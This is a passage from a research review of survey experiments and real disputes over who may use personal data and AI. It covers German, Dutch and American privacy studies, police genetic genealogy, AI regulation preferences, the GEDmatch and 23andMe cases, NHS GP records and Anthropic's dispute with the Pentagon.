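The type of data affected answers most. People were most accepting of the use of health data, followed by energy data (which was equally accepted in the UK in December) and then location data. Social media data was least accepted, but respondents always saw that scenario last, which may have lowered its score.

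Gerdon had predicted that people would favour public recipients, but overall they did not. University researchers had only a slight lead over company researchers in Germany and Spain. Public agencies did better than researchers only in Spain. Companies may have done so much better than in the German cancer experiment because "researchers at an Internet company" sound more like scientists than like a firm. An earlier German experiment, on which Nissenbaum also worked, even found a public authority less acceptable than a company as a recipient of data. Small changes in how a scenario describes an actor seem to be enough to change the ranking.

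Gerdon then adjusted for respondents' trust in each recipient, their privacy concerns and other characteristics. After this adjustment, company researchers were the most accepted recipients in Germany and the UK. Companies' disadvantage therefore probably comes largely from distrust, as Siegrist's theory of trust would suggest.

There was also some support for contextual integrity. Public agencies tended to be more acceptable when they used location data than when they used energy data. Companies were less acceptable when they used health data and more acceptable when they used location data, although in Germany the type of data hardly mattered. These differences were small, but the cancer experiment found no interaction of this kind.

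The ethics committee did not raise acceptance, and tended to score slightly below asking each person for consent. However, only the committee scenarios also stored everyone's information in a national data centre, so some respondents may have liked the committee but disliked the data centre. If independent oversight made up for distrust, the committee should have helped the company more than the university. Gerdon found some sign of this in Spain, but most of the interactions between recipient and safeguard were small enough to be due to chance.

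### Americans and the Dutch

Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, tested a much wider range of users and purposes. In May 2019 they showed 32 scenarios each to 329 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk and 511 people from a representative Dutch panel. In a typical scenario, a user such as the police or the respondent's employer analysed a certain amount of one type of data to infer something about the respondent for a stated purpose. Respondents rated their concern from 1 to 5.

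The five details allowed 6,912 combinations. Vitak and colleagues removed implausible ones, such as a doctor analysing data to improve traffic flow, which left 5,232. Respondents therefore did not have to judge nonsensical scenarios, but some users appeared with fewer purposes than others.

The table shows the gap in concern between the least and most worrying option for each detail, calculated from the published coefficients.

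| Detail | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.15 (from the respondent's main social media app to the employer's personnel department) | 0.26 (from the police to the employer's personnel department) |
| Purpose | 0.48 (from improving traffic flow to creating a national database of citizens) | 0.23 (the same two purposes, with some others tied for most worrying) |
| What the user infers | 0.23 (from general health to sexual orientation) | 0.17 (from places visited to sexual orientation) |
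| Type of data | 0.24 (from physical activity to emails) | 0.11 (from social media posts to photos and videos) |
| Amount of data | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The purpose mattered about three times as much as the user among Americans, while the two mattered nearly equally among the Dutch. Average concern was already high, at 4.20 in the United States and 3.95 in the Netherlands, so no detail could raise it much further.

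Compared with use by local government, police use lowered concern by 0.11 points among Dutch respondents but by only 0.02 among Americans, a difference that could be chance. When the purpose was fighting crime rather than reducing the spread of disease, concern was 0.06 points lower among the Dutch and 0.09 higher among Americans. Dutch respondents also had more trust in both national and local government. In opinion polls on facial recognition, by contrast, Americans trusted the police more than any other user. This may be because many people expect the police to look for faces, but fewer would expect them to infer someone's friendships or sexual orientation from a phone. The American sample was also 60% male and well educated, so it does not represent the country.

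In both of Vitak and colleagues' samples, general concern about mobile privacy was one of the strongest predictors of concern about the scenarios, and Gerdon also found that people with more general privacy concerns were less accepting. These results contradict Martin and Shilton's finding that people's general concern for privacy does little to predict how they judge a particular case. People's judgments depend on context, but also on their general attitude to privacy.

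### Trading privacy for solved crimes

*Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment that required people to make trade-offs. It surveyed 1,123 American adults from a probability-based panel. Respondents compared two possible police programmes side by side nine times, each time choosing the one that would be better for society. They could also answer that the police should not use the technique at all, but did so only 1% of the time.

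Each programme had six features with three options each. Tjader and colleagues used people's choices to estimate a coefficient for every option. A higher coefficient means the option made people more likely to choose a programme, and the three coefficients for a feature add up to roughly zero.

| Feature | Least popular option | Middle option | Most popular option | Range | Published importance |
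|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How police get DNA from relatives | Secretly (−0.46) | By warrant (0.20) | Voluntarily (0.26) | 0.72 | 33% |
| Additional cases solved | 25% more (−0.34) | 50% more (0.02) | 75% more (0.32) | 0.66 | 31% |
| Cases given priority | Crimes against minorities (−0.17) | Crimes against women (0.004) | Wrongful convictions (0.17) | 0.34 | 15% |
| Type of crime | Any crime (−0.17) | Serial murder or rape (0.082) | Violent crime (0.094) | 0.264 | 12% |
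| When police may use it | New cases (−0.10) | Cold cases (0.033) | Active cases (0.072) | 0.172 | 8% |
| Customer information that police see | Names and relationships (−0.005) | Names, relationships and DNA results (−0.004) | Names only (0.009) | 0.014 | 1% |

The ranges add up to 2.17. Relatives' privacy accounts for 33% of that total (0.72 ÷ 2.17), and customer privacy for 0.014 ÷ 2.17, which rounds to 1%. For cases solved, 0.66 ÷ 2.17 gives 30% instead of the published 31%, because the published coefficients are rounded.

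In the model, moving from a warrant to secret collection lowers a programme's score by 0.66 (from 0.20 to −0.46), and raising the number of additional cases solved from 25% to 75% increases it by the same amount (from −0.34 to 0.32). So a programme that takes relatives' DNA secretly and solves 75% more cases should be about as popular as one that gets a warrant and solves 25% more, if the two are otherwise the same. If only the method of collection differed, the model implies that about 66% of people would choose the programme with the warrant.

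Collection under a warrant scored only 0.06 lower than voluntary collection, so it recovered over 90% of the support that secret collection lost. This is strong evidence that a familiar legal check can matter to people. But secret collection lacks both a judge's approval and the relative's knowledge, and the experiment cannot show which of these people minded more. In most American jurisdictions the police may collect a relative's DNA secretly and without a warrant, for example from discarded rubbish.

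The published importance figures depend on the options offered. If the increase in solved cases had ranged only from 25% to 50%, its range would have been 0.36 and its importance about 19%, assuming people's preferences stayed the same. If secret collection had not been an option, the range for relatives' privacy would have shrunk from 0.72 to 0.06, and its importance from 33% to 4%. Tjader and colleagues chose the increases in solved cases to make people face real trade-offs, and say that most programmes probably could not achieve them.

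Direct questions can be a misleading guide to what affects people's choices. When asked, 79% of respondents said that policies should protect customers' privacy, and 82% said the same about relatives' privacy. Yet customer privacy made almost no difference to which programme people chose. Respondents may have put relatives first when they had to choose because customers had chosen to join a database and relatives had not. Only 63% said that the number of additional cases solved should affect whether the police may use the technique, but it influenced choices nearly as much as relatives' privacy did.

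The type of crime mattered less than earlier surveys suggested. In the 2018 survey by Guerrini, who also worked on this experiment, support was about twice as high for violent crimes as for nonviolent ones. Here the type of crime accounted for only 12% of the swing. However, the "any crime" option in this experiment included murder, whereas the earlier question asked about nonviolent crimes alone. Respondents also had five other features to weigh.

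The survey's direct questions showed broad but mostly conditional support. While 88% said police should use the technique to investigate crimes at least rarely, only 20% said always and 22% usually, and 5% said never. Support was stronger for identifying human remains, with half saying police should always use it. Regulation was favored by 78% and opposed by only 4%. Among people who did not oppose regulation, 54% wanted a role for the federal government and 14% for police leadership.

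The police ran the programme in every version of the choice experiment, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much the user matters. A direct question asked who should build the family trees, and respondents could choose more than one answer: 67% chose professional or independent genealogists, 24% chose the police and 23% chose other law enforcement staff. Respondents apparently prefer that someone outside the police do the most intrusive part of the work.

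Black Americans and women were less likely than others to accept any programme. These differences rest on only about 100 answers, or 1% of roughly 10,000 choices. In 2018, by contrast, Guerrini found that women were more supportive than men.

### Who should write the rules for AI

The largest experiment concerns the regulation of AI instead of its use. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms regulating themselves, and applied either nationally or internationally.

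A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Government rules had a 2.9-point advantage over self-regulation, and international rules had the same advantage over national ones.

When the effects in Lundgren and Tallberg's model are added up, people would choose international rules that governments write for safety 59% of the time, and national rules that technology firms write for innovation 41% of the time. They would choose firms' national rules for safety 53% of the time, and governments' international rules for innovation 47% of the time. On average, then, people would accept a regulator they like less to get the aim they prefer.

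The table shows that country and domain make a large difference. Figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that could be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries and domains | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| **Domain** | | | |
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6* | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
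| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| **Country** | | | |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

The overall result was reversed in China. Respondents there cared far more about who wrote the rules than what the rules were for, and they preferred national rules to international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg link this preference to earlier evidence that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

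People preferred a public regulator in policing but had no clear preference in the workplace. This fits the idea that people look for the authority that normally governs a setting, since companies already run workplaces. International rules were most attractive in warfare, where one country's choices directly affect others.

Opinion polls had suggested a much stronger preference for government. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, government led companies by 38 points as the choice to set and check safety standards, while Americans in this experiment preferred government by 2.8 points. Poll respondents were choosing only between regulators, whereas people in the experiment could also choose based on the purpose of the rules. The experiment may also understate the preference, since the regulator was one short line in a table.

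The preference for government also grew as people went through the questionnaire. Each respondent saw the three domains in random order, and the effect was about 3 to 4 points larger in the second or third domain than in the first. The overall average implies that the preference was only about half a point in the first domain. People may have started to notice the regulator only after several rounds, or may have begun to apply a rule to be consistent. The preference for safety did not change in this way.

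Lundgren and Tallberg found little evidence that the effect of one feature depended on another, for example that people wanted government rules mainly when the aim was safety. Trust had a more visible effect. People with more trust in their government preferred government rules more strongly, and people with more trust in technology firms preferred them less strongly. Even those who trusted technology firms slightly preferred that government write the rules.

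### Police, government and military AI

The experiments on AI in government come closer to varying the user. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, gave 4,200 respondents policing scenarios that varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used the AI, whether it analysed the public or looked for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the necessary money and expertise.

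People clearly preferred the local sheriff to the FBI. What the AI analysed mattered less, and opinions on it divided along political lines. The agency's resources and expertise had no effect. People therefore distinguish between police agencies, and polls about the police in general hide this difference. It is surprising that expertise had no effect, because a poorly equipped agency is more likely to misuse a complicated tool. But the result fits Earle and Cvetkovich's theory, in which perceived shared values matter more than track records.

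Using AI can change how people see an institution. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, a survey experiment by Collins and Jones with a nationally representative American sample, found that AI use lowered trust in police precincts, private companies and hospitals but slightly raised trust in government agencies. An organisation therefore cannot assume that existing trust will carry over to a new technology, and even a trusted hospital may lose a little trust when people learn that it uses AI.

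Another preregistered experiment varied what respondents read in scenarios about AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. When the scenarios described gains in efficiency, respondents' trust rose, but they felt less in control. When the scenarios drew attention to deeper problems, including whether anyone could challenge a decision, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A survey that describes only a system's benefits will probably overstate the support that system would have once people knew about its problems.

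Public support for military AI can change with the circumstances even when the user stays the same. Michael Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. The user was the United States throughout, so the change came from the purpose and the threat.

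Public opinion about autonomous weapons may not predict opinion about other military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which compares support for military AI in nine countries, treats fully autonomous lethal weapons as an edge case among a much broader set of uses. It offers two possible explanations of public opinion. People may judge military AI by what they think of AI in general, or their worries about human control of lethal weapons may spread to other military uses. Only the second explanation suggests that keeping a human in charge would substantially increase support.

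Experiments like these are still a small part of the research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% used ordinary surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments.

### Does the user outweigh the purpose and the safeguards?

Relative attribute importance allows a rough comparison of experiments that used different scales. The table applies the calculation from the genetic genealogy study to the two data-sharing experiments that report enough detail. The shares in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

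| Experiment | User | Purpose | Limits and safeguards | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cancer data | 43% | 17% | The same in every scenario | 40% (type of data) |
| Vitak and colleagues, Americans | 12% | 40% | Not varied | 48% (type and amount of data, what the user infers) |
| Vitak and colleagues, Dutch | 33% | 29% | Not varied | 37% (the same) |
| Tjader and colleagues, genetic genealogy | Always the police | 27% (type of crime and cases given priority) | 42% (relatives' and customers' privacy, when police may search) | 31% (cases solved) |

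The most influential factor differs between experiments. The user had the strongest influence in the German experiment, only just ahead of the type of data, but one of the weakest among Americans. Part of this difference comes from design. The German researchers offered two fairly similar medical purposes, whereas Vitak and colleagues offered eight, from easing traffic to a national database of citizens. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that people decide mainly by the user's identity. In the one experiment that varied both user and purpose widely in two countries, purpose mattered at least as much as the user among Americans and nearly as much among the Dutch.

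The polls on police facial recognition led to a similar conclusion, because support for the same police force varied greatly with the offence. The experiments also show that the user matters even when researchers hold the purpose constant. The company scored low in the German study, and participants preferred a sheriff to the FBI.

The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Support was nearly as high with a warrant as with consent in the genetic genealogy experiment, but an ethics committee did not make data use more acceptable in Germany, Spain or the UK. One explanation is that most Americans know what a warrant is and that a judge grants it, while few people have dealt with a data ethics committee. The scenarios also gave no reason to think the committee would ever refuse a request. Another explanation is that a safeguard's effect depends on the arrangement it replaces. The warrant replaced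 one that people strongly disliked, whereas the committee was compared with letting people decide for themselves.

The experiments barely address whether safeguards repair distrust, because almost none varied a safeguard for both a trusted and a distrusted user. Gerdon came closest, with the ethics committee and the internet company, and found only a weak sign of such an effect in Spain. Tjader and colleagues showed that a warrant can help the police, who start with a good deal of support, but did not test whether it would help a private company.

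### The limits of hypothetical choices

Respondents in these experiments give nothing up. The German researchers warn that far fewer people would actually share data than say they would, partly because sharing takes effort and partly because agreeing to help cancer research sounds virtuous. Blood samples may have done well because nobody had to give blood.

Hypothetical choices can still predict real ones. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with referendums in which some Swiss towns decided which foreign residents could become citizens. Voters had received a short description of each applicant, and survey respondents saw similar ones. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the effects of the applicants' characteristics were on average within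 about 2 percentage points of those in the real votes.

That is encouraging for experiments in the same format, such as those by Tjader and colleagues and by Lundgren and Tallberg. But the Swiss voters also decided from a written description, so the survey closely resembled the real task. People living under a police DNA programme rarely see its features in a table. Few would learn that the police had secretly collected a relative's DNA, so secret collection may reduce support for a real programme less than it did in the experiment, at least until a newspaper reports it.

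Careless answers are another problem. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a demanding attention check, although the results were much the same without them. Respondents also chose the proposal on the left 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content. The gap of nearly 12 points between left and right is almost as large as the effect of safety over innovation. It does not bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often on both sides, but it shows that many people held their preferences lightly.

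Scenarios also leave out uncertainty. Respondents could take it as given that a programme would solve 75% more cases, or that a company would keep their data safe. In practice, people hear such claims from organisations with an interest in making them, and find out later whether they were true. An organisation may also change its rules, as GEDmatch did when it made an exception for one detective, but a survey scenario doesn't let respondents react to such a change.

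## What happened when control was disputed or changed hands

In each of the four disputes below, control of a capability changed hands or nearly did. Two concern DNA, one medical records and one military use of AI. When a website breaks a promise about DNA data, or a company that holds it goes bankrupt, researchers can count how many of the people affected change a setting, delete an account or do nothing.

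### GEDmatch and the police

A retired businessman named Curtis Rogers and a retired engineer started GEDmatch as a hobby project in 2010 so that people who had tested with different DNA companies could compare results. *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One* explains that users upload their own data files by hand. In the Golden State Killer case, California investigators uploaded the killer's profile under a fake name, and GEDmatch found out when the public did. A genealogist on the case also uploaded the profile to a larger site, MyHeritage, without telling the company. According to The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023), an FBI lawyer had approved this on the view that the police may go wherever the public goes.

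After the arrest, GEDmatch limited police searches to the most serious cases. According to The Legal Genealogist's *Law enforcement matching now opt-in only*, users who objected even to those searches still had to expose their profiles to criminal investigations if they wanted full use of the site for family research.

Rogers then allowed police to search the site over an assault in Utah, which its rules did not cover, without telling users. He later said the case was "as close to a homicide as you can get". Prominent genealogists protested, and on 18 May 2019 the site excluded every account from police searches unless the user opted in. Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police* reports that on the same day the site widened its definition of violent crime to include robbery and aggravated assault. The new rules therefore allowed searches for more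 types of crime, but only among users who had agreed.

The revolt seems to have been more about the broken rule than about police searches themselves, as Pettit's account of unchecked power would lead one to expect. Route Fifty's *A DNA Company Wants You to Help Catch Criminals* describes a 2018 poll of 639 genealogists in which 85% were reasonably comfortable with police using GEDmatch to find serial rapists and killers, although those crimes are much worse than the Utah assault.

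By late October 2019, 185,000 of GEDmatch's 1.3 million users (14%) had opted in to police searches, according to *Detective granted 'game-changing' warrant to search genetic database* (Murphy and Hill, 2019). By contrast, 79% of Americans in the 2018 survey by Guerrini and colleagues supported police searches of such sites. In July 2020, 280,000 of GEDmatch's 1.45 million profiles (19%) were opted in. By 2023, the genealogist Leah Larkin, a critic of police searches, estimated that about 700,000 of some 1.8 million profiles (39%) were open to them. GEDmatch does not routinely publish the number.

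Survey respondents could have been sincere despite the 65-point gap between the survey and the 2019 figure. They were saying whether the police should search a database, while GEDmatch's users had to volunteer their own profiles, and many may never have learned they had a choice. DNAeXplained's *GEDmatch implements required opt in for law enforcement matching* (2019), a genealogist's blog post that urged readers to opt in, predicted a low figure because people ignore settings and many account holders had left the site or died.

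### Whether GEDmatch's limits held

Within two months, the new setting failed to keep the police out. In July 2019 an Orlando detective, Michael Fields, asked a Florida judge for a warrant to search all of GEDmatch's profiles, regardless of what their owners had chosen. The judge agreed, and the site complied within 24 hours. Fields described his method at a police convention, where several officers asked him for a copy of the warrant. Legal experts told Murphy and Hill that the warrant appeared to be the first of its kind.

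Some genealogists who worked with the police had also found a way to make one of GEDmatch's comparison tools display people who had opted out, without the judge's approval that a warrant requires. At a conference in July 2023, one of them admitted to doing this "maybe up to a dozen" times. Records that The Intercept reviewed describe another genealogist planning in 2020 to hide that her organisation had identified someone through an opted-out profile.

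GEDmatch's owner, Verogen, confirmed the substance of the story that November. In its *Notice regarding investigations into FIGG practitioners circumventing GEDmatch settings* (2023), it said that a small number of practitioners had evaded users' settings, trained others to do so and doctored reports to hide it. Verogen closed the loopholes and required a further binding contract for police access.

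The FBI also searched databases that were closed to it. After the murders of four University of Idaho students in November 2022, a private laboratory searched the two databases that allowed police use and found only distant relatives of the person whose DNA was on a knife sheath, one of whom declined to give a sample. The FBI took over on 10 December and uploaded the profile to MyHeritage and the main GEDmatch database, both of which nominally barred such searches. Nine days later it gave Idaho police the name of Bryan Kohberger, who pleaded guilty in 2025.

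A Justice Department policy told investigators to use only databases that notify users of possible police searches. But *Order on Defendant's Motion to Suppress Re* (2025), from Idaho's Fourth Judicial District Court, notes that the policy was, by its own terms, internal guidance that set no legal limits. The judge held that the defendant, Kohberger, had not shown a breach of his constitutional rights and declined to suppress the evidence. Because the hearing concerned the defendant's rights, it provided no remedy for users whose sites had promised to keep the police out.

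The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025) quotes Erin Murphy, a law professor, who thought the episode taught police that "the rules have no meaning". Steve Kramer, the former FBI lawyer who had approved the MyHeritage upload in 2018, instead saw the rules as a framework that investigators might have to depart from in a serious case. Surveys suggest that many people would agree with Kramer about a quadruple murder. However, the surveys usually ask whether police should be able to search a database, and seldom whether they should do so after its operator has told users that police can't.

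This evidence does not show how much legitimacy the police lost because of the breaches. The share of profiles open to them grew between 2019 and 2023, despite the Florida warrant, but most users had probably not heard of the loophole by then. Nobody has published a count of users who left after the news broke. The records also leave out relatives who never joined any site, who perhaps have the strongest reason to object.

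### 23andMe's bankruptcy and sale

23andMe sells saliva tests for ancestry and inherited health risks. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 breach in which hackers reached the personal data of about 7 million customers. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts between the filing and a hearing in late June, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the opinion in which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the company's sale. About 13 million remained, so roughly 13% had left.

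Regeneron, a drug company, beat six other bidders in the May auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. The runner-up was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up shortly after the bankruptcy filing to buy the company. On 9 June, while Regeneron was still the chosen buyer, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to block any sale of genetic data without each customer's express consent (WRVO, *Dozens of states sue to block the sale of 23andMe personal genetic data*, 2025). They sued even though Regeneron had promised to honour 23andMe's privacy policies.

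The court reopened the bidding, and TTAM won on 13 June with $305 million. Five days later 17 states and the District of Columbia said they did not oppose the new sale, and nine more states joined them the next day.

The states mainly cited reasons other than the non-profit's charitable purpose. In a filing quoted in Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025), they argued that TTAM was "arguably an affiliate of the Debtors and not a third party" because Wojcicki had founded and run 23andMe. They added that no DNA would physically or electronically move. In a later filing, described in Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025), they reasoned that customers' original consent to 23andMe appeared to cover its conversion into a non-profit. They still maintained that the company had no right to auction the data to an outsider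 without asking customers.

In Nissenbaum's terms, the states treated the recipient as unchanged, so they saw no new flow of information to judge. TTAM also went beyond the existing policy. It promised not to share personal information with insurers, accepted limits on future sales, and agreed to set up an independent privacy board. It also agreed to follow privacy laws from which a non-profit might be exempt. Without that promise, customers could have had less legal protection than under a commercial buyer.

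Wojcicki had also been in charge when the breach happened. That would have counted against her if the states had judged her on competence, whereas Earle and Cvetkovich's theory of shared values fits their decision more easily. But the states were litigants with limited time and a better offer, and their lawyers' reasons may differ from the public's.

Five states (California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah) continued to oppose the sale. Neil Richards, a law professor appointed through the court process as consumer privacy ombudsman, supported their objection. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* reports that Richards wanted customers to give separate consent, partly because worried customers had sent him messages. Since 2007, 23andMe had warned in its policy that data might change hands in a sale of the business, but on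 other pages of its website it assured customers that they controlled their genetic information. Richards could not say for certain whether the sale was consistent with what the company had told them.

The judge approved the sale on 27 June without requiring customers' consent. He reasoned that they would deal with the same business, staff and privacy policy, and probably would not understand why anyone was asking. He also thought the deal might collapse if TTAM had to persuade customers to opt in. Wojcicki had testified that the customers in California and Texas alone were equivalent to about three years of growth. Both the buyer and the court evidently expected many people not to reply, whatever they thought of the sale.

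More than 40 states reached an $18 million settlement over the breach in July 2026, according to KSL's *Utah, 40 other states reach $18M settlement with 23andMe after data breach*. California reached a separate $6 million settlement in October, which still needs court approval and preserves customers' right to delete their data, according to Smalley (2026), in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*.

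The 1.9 million deletions don't measure opposition to a commercial buyer, because the count covers the whole period from the filing to the hearing, including weeks when nobody knew who the buyer would be. Customers may have been reacting to the breach, the bankruptcy or the publicity. No comparable count exists for the period after TTAM took over, so it is unclear whether the change of buyer slowed the deletions. The better evidence that people judge a non-profit differently comes from the states, though they considered the founder's return as well as the legal form.

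### GP records in England

In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems, announced that it would begin collecting patient records from GP practices (family doctors' surgeries) across England on 1 July. It planned to replace names and other direct identifiers with codes and share the data for health planning and research. Patients who wanted their records to stay at the surgery had about six weeks to tell their GP.

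Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners protested that few patients knew about the plan. On 8 June the government postponed the start to September. In June more than a million people registered a national opt-out, which stops the health service from using confidential information about them for research and planning. By the end of the summer about 3 million people, roughly one patient in twenty, had opted out, including those who did so in earlier years.

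In July a health minister withdrew the start date and told GPs that the collection would wait for four changes. Patients had to be able to have uploaded data deleted, surgeries had to clear the backlog of opt-outs, researchers had to work on the data inside a secure system instead of receiving copies, and the government had to run a public information campaign. Action by about 5% of patients, together with pressure from doctors, had changed the terms for the rest.

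The plan did not change who held the original records, and GPs would keep using them as before. People objected to the new recipient and the new purpose, and in particular to the possibility that commercial companies would gain access. This fits the surveys on health data, in which people were more willing to share their data for their own care than for any other purpose.

The opt-out figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The deadline and the press coverage made people act quickly, and some may have wanted only more time to think. Many who meant to refuse the whole plan also seem to have picked the wrong form. The national opt-out limited what the health service could do with their data, but only a separate form, given to their surgery, would have kept their records from leaving it.

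### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a security threat, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith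 Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is awkward for anyone who hopes AI companies will police how customers use their models, because a limit on use means little unless the company can enforce it, and the government objected to the company having that power.

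Evidence of public opinion on the dispute comes mainly from one online survey of 1,976 adults. The polling company Morning Consult conducted it on 25 February 2026, while the Pentagon was still issuing ultimatums and months before the court rulings. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the results for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that commissioned the poll. In the survey, 53% of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% thought companies must give the military full access.

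Among people who knew of the dispute, 50% saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security. The memo also lists figures of 47% and 29%, probably for the whole sample, but does not identify the group they cover. Only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56% had heard not much or nothing at all, and 30% were unsure what to think of supply-chain designations.

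These results seem to conflict with other polls from the same year. More of Verasight's respondents gave the final say on safety to the government than to AI companies, and the AI Policy Institute found a similar preference for government standards. A simple explanation is that people side with whichever party wants to restrain the other, which was the government in the safety polls and the company in the Pentagon dispute.

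The results by party, mostly those for Democrats, give this explanation some support. In the Morning Consult survey, 58% of Democrats would let companies restrict uses, yet most Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's June poll wanted the government to lead on safety standards. A preference for restraint could explain both results, while dislike of the Trump administration could explain only the first, since the same administration would be setting the standards.

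Republicans' answers were more mixed. Only 43% would let companies restrict how their AI is used, and 54% supported using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, compared with 28% of Democrats. But 65% of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use their products differently. Many Republicans apparently want companies to set limits and the government to be able to override them.

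Another explanation is that respondents were judging the uses and cared little about who imposed the limits. The question about restrictions named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which are unpopular. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, and 54% thought AI mass surveillance too dangerous, compared with 30% who thought it necessary for safety. A company that refuses to take part in something unpopular will attract support whether or not people think it has the right to refuse.

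Police searches of DNA databases offer a partial check, because companies were restricting a popular use. Most respondents in the 2018 survey thought that DNA testing companies should disclose customer information to the police, at a time when the largest companies were resisting. But the question did not mention the companies' policies. A survey could settle the matter by separately varying the use and who restricts it. For example, half the respondents might read that a company refuses to let the army use its AI to find missing soldiers, and the other half that it refuses to help with surveillance of citizens.

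People who favoured Anthropic's limits did not necessarily trust the company. Asked which institution they most trusted on AI decisions, 14% of respondents chose AI companies and 14% the military. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with only 22%, and 25% were not sure. Support for a limit seems to depend little on trust in whoever sets it, at least when the limit blocks something people dislike.

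### Defaults, inertia and self-selected users

Surveys collect opinions even from people who had none before being asked, while evidence from real disputes mostly shows what people did not do. The clearest comparison is FamilyTreeDNA, a rival to GEDmatch. In January 2019 the press revealed that it had been working quietly with the FBI and had changed its terms, without notifying customers, to allow searches in violent crime cases. It kept the searches and let customers opt out. After a week, fewer than 1% of its US customers had done so, according to Route Fifty.

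| Case | Result of doing nothing | Action people could take | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEDmatch, 2019 | Police may not search the profile | Opt in | 14% after five months |
| FamilyTreeDNA, 2019 | Police may search the profile | Opt out | Under 1% of US customers after a week |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Data stays with the company under its new owner | Delete the account | About 13% in three months |
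| GP records in England, 2021 | NHS Digital collects the record | Register an opt-out | About 5%, including earlier opt-outs |

Between 86% and more than 99% of people kept the default setting. Most profiles were open to police searches on FamilyTreeDNA and closed to them on GEDmatch, although the two genealogy sites offered much the same service. Looking at only one site's figure could therefore give a misleading impression of whether genealogists accept police searches.

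Both figures are compatible with the 2018 survey if only a fraction of users ever looked at the setting. If 79% of users at each site approved of police searches, as in the survey, GEDmatch's 14% opt-in rate would mean that about 18% of users had looked (0.18 × 0.79 ≈ 0.14). FamilyTreeDNA's 1% opt-out rate would mean that about 5% had looked in the first week (0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.01). Both are plausible, but so are many other combinations, including ones in which support was much lower, so neither figure is a reliable measure of opinion.

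People seem to choose differently when asked directly than when left to find a setting. More than 80% of 23andMe's customers had chosen to take part in its medical research, for which the company shares data without names. In surveys, however, companies were the least popular recipients of genetic data. Part of the difference must come from who the customers are, because anyone who pays a company to read their DNA has already accepted a company as a recipient. 23andMe also offers the choice with a kit that customers are keen to use, and it presents the recipient as medical research.

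The same self-selection affects surveys taken after a scandal. Suppose 30% of 23andMe's 14.9 million customers objected to the sale, and all 1.9 million who deleted their accounts were among them. About 2.6 million objectors would remain, or 20% of the 13 million customers left. Surveys of customers before and after the deletions would show the share who objected falling by a third, although nobody had changed their mind.

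## Where public judgement and measured risk part

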